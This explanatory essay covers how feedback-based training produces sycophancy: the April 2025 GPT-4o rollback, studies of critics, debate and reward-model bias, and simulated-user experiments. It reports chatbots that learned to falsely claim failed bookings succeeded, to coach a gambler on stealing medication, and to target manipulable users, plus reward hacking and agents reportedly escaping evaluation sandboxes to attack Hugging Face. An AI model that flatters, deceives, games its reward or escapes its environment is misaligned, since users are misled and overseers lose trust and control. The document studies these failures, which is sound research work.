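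The paper's findings on rhetoric are less certain than those on false claims, because what counts as empty or evasive language can't be checked against a product list. One category is paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, when a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, the trained chatbot promoted the cheapest model, saying it "may meet your requirement". It praised the price and the bagless design but didn't mention that the list didn't specify the model's filter, or that a slightly more expensive model definitely had the right one.

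The language model o3-mini flagged answers that contained paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording or unverified claims. In a regression on the simulated customers' purchases, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in true utility before training and 0.89 after, which made it the most harmful of the four.

People hardly agreed about these categories. Ten people judged each of 30 answers, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.03 for vague wording to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The model judge matched the majority on 70% to 90% of answers, but with so little agreement, the majority is an unreliable standard. In another study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their own verdicts, and 89% to 96% of those verdicts agreed with the judge. The researchers warn that reading the reasoning probably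 influenced them.

### When the outcome comes in time

Real delayed feedback would avoid the simulator's mistakes. It is most practical when the outcome comes soon, the user notices it, and someone can trace it to a particular answer. A shop could record whether a customer returned a product the chatbot had recommended, and a coding assistant could record whether the code it wrote ran.

The quickest signal is the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that gives the model this message and checks which words in its earlier answer become less probable as a result. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the method can penalize the words that broke the instruction. It has no such message to use when a customer leaves the conversation and discovers a week later that they bought the wrong television.

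*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer delay. A browser extension asked people to rate their chatbot conversations on everyday topics, then asked again when they opened an email that seemed related. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, who rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, and 32 of those changes were decreases. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently emailing colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

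Trust was the only one of the five qualities tested that changed significantly, and its drop was only just significant (p = 0.045). With eight participants, this result is no more than suggestive. The study is more useful for showing the practical difficulties. More than half of the conversations never got a second rating, and a related email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

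Later ratings don't always reverse earlier ones; sometimes they show a smaller advantage. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot were more willing to recommend the experience than a control group was, by 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later.

Liang and colleagues' theory also shows why a short wait may not be enough. If raters see the first $N$ steps after a conversation, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

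$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If rewards range over one point, $N$ is 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is at most 0.05. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it can be as large as 60. Waiting therefore helps quickly only when later consequences matter much less than early ones, which is a reasonable assumption for a vacuum cleaner and a poor one for a career.

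People do take advice from chatbots that has long-term consequences. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. By the time the results of a career change are clear, the developer will probably have replaced the model that recommended it. The user also never sees how the other choice would have turned out.

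Developers may not learn of users' regret either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users had sent personal messages written by the assistant and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could find these cases only because the users came back and said so. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

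People can't always tell how a chatbot has affected them, even later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Someone whose friendships start to feel like more effort can't tell whether the chatbot is responsible, so asking them to rate it again later would not help. Comparing the randomly assigned groups can detect the effect, but it measures the effect of the chatbot as a whole and doesn't show the developer which answers to reward.

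## Training on users' ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million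 people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI had published on 29 April.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains its updates on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory (stored information about the user) and included fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when staff assessed it individually.

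Before the launch, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and users' apparent approval, and chose to launch.

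The A/B test was a weak check on this update. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. If users give a thumbs-up for agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a test that counts the same ratings makes that change look like an improvement. Casper and colleagues had warned about this kind of circular test two years earlier.

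### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI has first-hand knowledge of its own release dates, rewards, test results and reasons for launching, and much of what it disclosed was embarrassing. It was less sure why the model became sycophantic. In an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

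Two changes to a reward can together make training favour a wrong answer, even if neither would do so alone. In an invented example, the original reward scores an agreeable wrong answer 0.30 points below an honest one. One change raises the agreeable answer's relative score by 0.20, and another raises it by 0.15. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both, the agreeable answer leads by 0.05 and training starts to favour it.

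OpenAI's two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the use of ratings was new. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and says this update focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says the update added a reward based on these ratings. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the second account to mean that the company had never used such a reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

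To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models. Neither account mentions such a test. The ratings are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown. There is much stronger evidence that a trial with real users failed to reveal the problem.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Paid annotators rate whatever the developer gives them, usually following instructions and sometimes with a reference answer. Users choose when to rate the answers to their own questions, and they apply their own standards without a reference answer. They know what they wanted, which helps them judge the answer, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they also have a personal stake in being told they are right.

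Users also introduce bias by choosing when to rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chat models for a live product, reports that users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and then rated the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to reward flattery.

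The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict a rating fairly well from the activity alone. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Neither shortcut requires judging the latest answer. Yet in a small study, models that predicted user signals had ranked chatbots in largely the same order as the team's ordinary reward model. The flaws became a problem when the team optimised for the signals directly.

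*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on real users' "Love" reactions. Messages that received this reaction often contained phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the model learned to overuse them. A warm goodbye may be a fair sign that a conversation went well, but adding one doesn't make the conversation better. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the original model's answers, 2.0% after training with a moderate weight on the reactions and 2.8% with a heavy weight. The model trained with the heavy weight sometimes said it repeatedly.

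### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Unlike most annotators, users also reveal who they are in their conversations with the model, which matters for training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published about five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to treat easily influenced users differently.

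They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same model. The simulator scored each answer from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and the researchers then trained the chatbot on these and repeated the process. There were four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling or drinking.
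- In booking chats, the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In political chats, users' questions revealed their opinions.

When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, much as the agent in the CUDA example hid failed installations. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered taking medication from work to sell, the chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

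The researchers thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward such answers, so they divided these users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, and the rest did not. Each user's short profile described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

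The profiles made the groups easy to tell apart, but the model could also use arbitrary clues. In a version where half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, it learned to target the users who liked red. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. In that version, it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

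### What the countermeasures did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had trouble recognising this subtler behaviour, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions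 gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. None of OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o launch measured sycophancy. A suitable test would probably have caught such a widespread change, but it could miss behaviour that appears only with certain users.

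### What simulated users can show

A simulation can show how training responds to a given pattern of ratings, but not how many people rate that way. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made their simulated users reward bad advice, and they chose the 2% figure. They also made the booking tool fail every time and, in the advice setting, assumed that users who took the harmful action would have a good experience. They accept that this is unrealistic in places, and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it would be.

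They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such ratings. That seems likely, but the minority's influence also depends on how developers select the data. Here, training used only the highest- and lowest-rated sixteenths of conversations. If the selection pooled all users and the gameable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied nearly a third of the positive examples. Their influence in a real product could be smaller, or larger if they rate more often than others.

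The behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to the public would be expensive and possibly unethical.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

Experiments can at least test whether people rate sycophantic replies more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply.

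Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Afterwards, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many were fooled rather than knowingly choosing flattery. But Cheng and colleagues compared only approving answers with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so their experiments can't show whether people rate flattery more highly than ordinary politeness.

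Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the default had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The table shows how much higher they rated the other versions than the accuracy-first one on five-point scales. It also gives results from a separate test of factual accuracy when a user keeps insisting on a wrong answer.

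| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings, but the sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the default. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences between versions. The political topics had no correct answer, so participants were not choosing false answers over true ones. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked the tone in which the accuracy-first version disagreed with them.

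Strong flattery may put people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies to set scenarios about personal and work conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived quality was higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but it fell once replies became sycophantic, and perceived warmth usually fell too. However, the participants weren't judging flattery about their own behaviour, which may be harder to notice.

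Taken together, the studies give better evidence that people prefer approval to criticism than that they want unlimited flattery. The weaker preference, for approval, is enough to cause trouble in training because optimisation can widen even a small reward gap in favour of agreement.

Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to change their ratings much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about their own conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. It lowered perceived quality significantly only when it also said that such agreement harms relationships and well-being, and then by 0.14 standard deviations. Every participant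 used the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the banners removed its advantage over an honest one.

According to the abstract, the labels did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence on people's judgement. Under the researchers' preregistered standard, a label counts as ineffective only if the data rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the data did not rule out improvements of 0.19 and 0.20 with the two explicit labels, so that result is inconclusive.

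### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try updates early. Sycophancy has not disappeared from OpenAI's later models. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default GPT-5.4-mini matched users' stated views on questions about language research 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

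*CharacterFlywheel* stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct reward after an experiment with them failed. It now uses them as additional scores when ranking sampled answers, which limits their influence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends trying different weights for users' reactions. The moderate weight prevented the repeated goodbyes, but "bye" was still almost three times as common as before training.

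*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a newer method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can then reward some behaviours and penalise others. Longer periods should help with advice that people come to regret, as with the shopping assistant. But they won't necessarily reduce sycophancy if developers measure long-term satisfaction by how often people return, because Cheng's participants were also more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side.

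## Giving raters critics, or replacing them with models

A general warning about sycophancy did little to change how people rated a sycophantic chatbot. Pointing out a specific mistake may work better, since confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding it. Researchers have therefore trained language models to write critiques for raters. Developers can also replace the raters with a model or a program.

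### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories and articles, with no time limit. Those who saw eight model-written critiques of the summary listed about 50% more flaws than those who saw none. But people who read the critiques may accept false ones, so a longer list doesn't prove better judgement.

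The researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and record the flaw. Other participants, who were looking for flaws, found the intended one 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws other people listed were valid. They accepted 73% of the flaws found without help and 71% of those found with help. The proportion of invalid flaws hardly changed, but people listed more flaws when they had help, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

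### Planting bugs in code

OpenAI later tried a similar method on computer programs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They used contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers to help train it.

A contractor edited a bug into one of ChatGPT's programs and described it as if they had found it while reviewing the code. The instructions asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one taken from the contractor's own description. They scored each critique's overall quality and whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, made trivial complaints or invented problems. A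 reward model learned to predict the overall scores, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI used RLHF to train a tool for correcting the raters in RLHF. This is only partly circular, because the contractors judging its critiques knew about at least one real bug in most of the programs. They agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

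For comparison, other contractors reviewed programs without help. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and took a median of 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

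The researchers also tested critiques on bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, using programs in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem. Contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written each one.

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

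The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so both kinds of help clearly beat an unaided person. The results can't show whether CriticGPT was better with or without a person. The programs were short, none spanned several files, and the models are more than two years old.

### Real bugs and invented ones

A long critique is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating several critiques and choosing among them. They made the critic quote part of the program and comment on it, in four different ways, and kept the two versions with the highest learned reward. In each of three further rounds, they extended both versions in four ways, which gave 28 critiques in all. They then picked the critique $c$ with the highest value of

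$$r(c) + w\,n(c)$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $n$ is the number of quoted passages and $w$ is a bonus for each passage. A higher $w$ produces longer critiques, which find more real bugs and contain more false complaints.

People working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer trivial or invented problems, though more than the critiques of people working alone. For a given amount of false criticism, these teams found more real problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of $w$.

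The best balance for training between missing bugs and rejecting sound programs is unknown. Suppose a fifth of programs have a bug, and unaided raters approve half of these and reject 5% of the sound programs. They are wrong 14% of the time. Suppose that with a critic they approve only 20% of the buggy programs but reject 15% of the sound ones. They are now wrong 16% of the time, but their approval rate has fallen by 30 points for buggy programs and only 10 for sound ones, so training on their verdicts could still produce fewer bugs.

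The harm from false complaints depends largely on whether they are random. If a critic regularly reports nonexistent problems in programs that use an unfamiliar library, training will teach the policy to avoid that library. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may add such consistent biases. It was too expensive for them to train a coding model on labels from raters who used critics, so they did not test their assumption that catching more bugs leads to a better model.

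### What planted errors can measure

Planted errors also let a developer test the raters. Suppose the developer gives raters 200 outputs with planted errors, without telling them about the errors, and they accept 100. Their false positive rate is then 50%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Mixing in outputs known to be correct shows how often raters reject good work. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers for anything else the raters judge.

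However, training favors errors that raters accept, so the model's errors can differ from the planted ones. Suppose raters accept 20% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, and the planted set contains equal numbers of each. The test gives a false positive rate of 50%. If the model also starts with equal numbers and training keeps only the errors that raters accept, four fifths of the remaining errors are subtle. Raters will then accept 68% of the model's errors, although they are no less careful than before. Wen's raters accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, which a test with a fixed set of planted errors would not have revealed.

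In McAleese's data, the planted bugs were more serious and harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own bugs. CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among them. The comparison set of ChatGPT's own bugs included only those a rater had already noticed, so it was skewed toward bugs that are easier to find. Neither set represents the errors that raters approve and training therefore reinforces.

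The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some contractors may also have believed a false complaint, since nobody had an answer key.

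McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help raters judge solutions to difficult programming contest problems. For each problem, they sampled ChatGPT's solutions until they had one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique of each solution. Critics may face the same disadvantage in training, which also searches through many outputs. However, this critic was an early version, and a better one might help more.

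### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Someone might correctly reject a flawed proof because it is badly written, without noticing the flaw. The same person could accept a better-written proof with the same flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions in which experts marked the errors, in subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language.

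For some datasets, experts or models introduced the errors deliberately. For the main medical dataset, models answered adversarially selected questions and experts marked the mistakes. One group of programming examples contains arguments that reach the right verdict on whether a program is correct but misidentify its errors. A judge who checks only the verdict would accept all of them.

In the version presented at AAAI 2026, Recchia and colleagues marked 222 of the 319 medical solutions and 382 of the 396 science solutions as reliable enough to use. They tested whether models could recognise a flawed solution and identify the flaw. On some tasks, the "expert baseline" beat every model. This baseline was a clinician's performance in medicine, but in science and mathematics it was the agreement between the solutions' authors and OpenAI's o3, which had seen solutions labelled as correct or flawed.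 The researchers did not test whether critiques help people, though their datasets would suit such an experiment.

### Debates between models

A critique can mislead a rater who hears no reply to it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong.

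*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, using participants who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Participants' accuracy in judging the claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each group started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant in the main group chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

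The increase after the debate was significant, but the main group had started below the 50% expected from guessing. By a rough calculation from the counts these percentages imply, their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing or than the single-adviser group's. Two other groups also read debates, then discussed them with people or with models. Across all three groups, about 59% of people were right after reading a debate, compared with 48% before, which is better evidence that debates help. The discussions afterwards did not significantly improve accuracy further.

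Confident judgements were more reliable. In a combined sample, 61.3% of all answers given after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Developers could discard uncertain labels, but they would lose most of the data. This could also backfire if training makes wrong answers more convincing, since Wen's raters became more confident in some of their mistakes.

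Earlier results with debate were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates failed to help judges in two 2022 experiments. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They also cite two 2026 experiments that used debate in training. One improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The other reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

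### Showing the reasoning

Developers could also show raters the model's reasoning, on the theory that people can check the steps even if they can't check the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and planted errors in some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for errors and said which format they preferred.

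| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors, so a format that people like doesn't necessarily help them check the work.

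Lim and colleagues also emphasise the difference in false alarms, but each participant searched for errors in only one problem, presented in all six formats. The published rates match 2 false alarms in 26 solutions with plain steps and 5 in 24 with smaller problems, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in locating errors is more reliable. Participants located the error in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and 12 of 21 with the plan format. However, they could compare six versions of the same problem, which a rater normally can't do. The study also provides little evidence on whether seeing reasoning is better than not seeing it, because a direct answer contains hardly any steps in which to locate an error.

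### Models as judges

Models are cheaper than people and can be excellent at finding errors when they have the evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), model judges caught at least 99% of planted errors on average, however detailed the reasoning they saw. But they always had the material that exposed each error. More detailed reasoning also led some of the models to reject sound work more often.

Without an answer key, the results are less consistent. Carro and colleagues had models judge the same kind of debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Wu found that model judges can also change a correct verdict when someone challenges it.

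A judge model trained on human preferences learns to predict raters' choices, so it inherits any bias that most of them share. A general chatbot asked to judge could have similar biases, because it may also have been trained on human preferences.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began that way, they scored it above a wrong answer 22.6% less often on average.

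The researchers also tested what happened when the user suggested an answer, using only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
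| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The newer models agreed with correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones, but even the best accepted nearly a quarter of the wrong ones. DeBERTa rejected 40% of correct suggestions on questions it had previously answered correctly, so any suggestion seems to have made its choices less stable. A preference for agreement therefore probably doesn't fully explain its 63.3% figure.

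Fein and colleagues could correct some biases without retraining. A reward model represents an answer as a list of numbers $h$ before it calculates a score. To correct a bias against hedging, the researchers compared the average lists for hedged and direct answers. The difference between these averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ associated with hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's list that pointed in this direction:

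$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the bias against hedging, and similar corrections reduced biases related to length and the order of options. Correcting for agreement didn't work, because lowering agreement with wrong suggestions also lowered agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. Removing a bias may also improve accuracy very little. When reward models chose among 64 answers to school mathematics problems, correcting for length raised their average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

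Some of these biases may not come from raters. Developers had selected training data to stop the newer reward models favouring long answers, and several of those models now preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. The reward models also slightly favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train language models to find comparisons on which several preference models disagree, so that people can label them. The researchers acknowledge that the preference models may agree on a wrong prediction. The method also uses human preference as the standard, so it can't detect a mistake that most raters share.

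Discussion between judges doesn't reliably solve this either. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of seven models and instructed some of them to hold false beliefs. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical ones.

### Automatic checks

A unit test runs a program and compares the result with the correct one, so confident comments and tidy formatting can't influence it. In OpenAI's contest experiment, the official tests supplied the correct verdicts, which contractors struggled to reach even with critiques.

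Tests can still miss errors. Suppose a program fails on 5% of possible inputs. It will pass two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time ($0.95^2$) and 34 tests 17% of the time ($0.95^{34}$). If it fails on only 0.5% of inputs, it will pass all 34 tests 84% of the time. Training rewards whatever passes, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones the tests miss, as happened with the two easy tests Wen's team used.

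Checking only the final answer to a mathematics or science problem can also miss mistakes in the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained a mistake. In eight, the mistake was in an exploratory step or the model corrected it. Seven had mistakes in side remarks, and another seven had calculation errors that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. These mistakes matter little to a user who needs only the answer, but a student who learns from the explanation could pick up any that the model left uncorrected.

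A capable system may also attack the check itself. Formenti and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during an internal evaluation and, in pursuit of a high score, went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during testing, but automatic rewards used in training also need protection from the systems they score.

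A program can test whether code gives the right output, but many tasks, such as advising a grieving person wisely, have no automatic check. Developers can combine several rewards, as OpenAI did for the withdrawn GPT-4o update. In its account of the update, OpenAI didn't give the rewards' weights or, apart from the users' ratings, specify which scores came from people, models or programs. Outsiders can't tell from that account how much a rater's mistake could have influenced the model.
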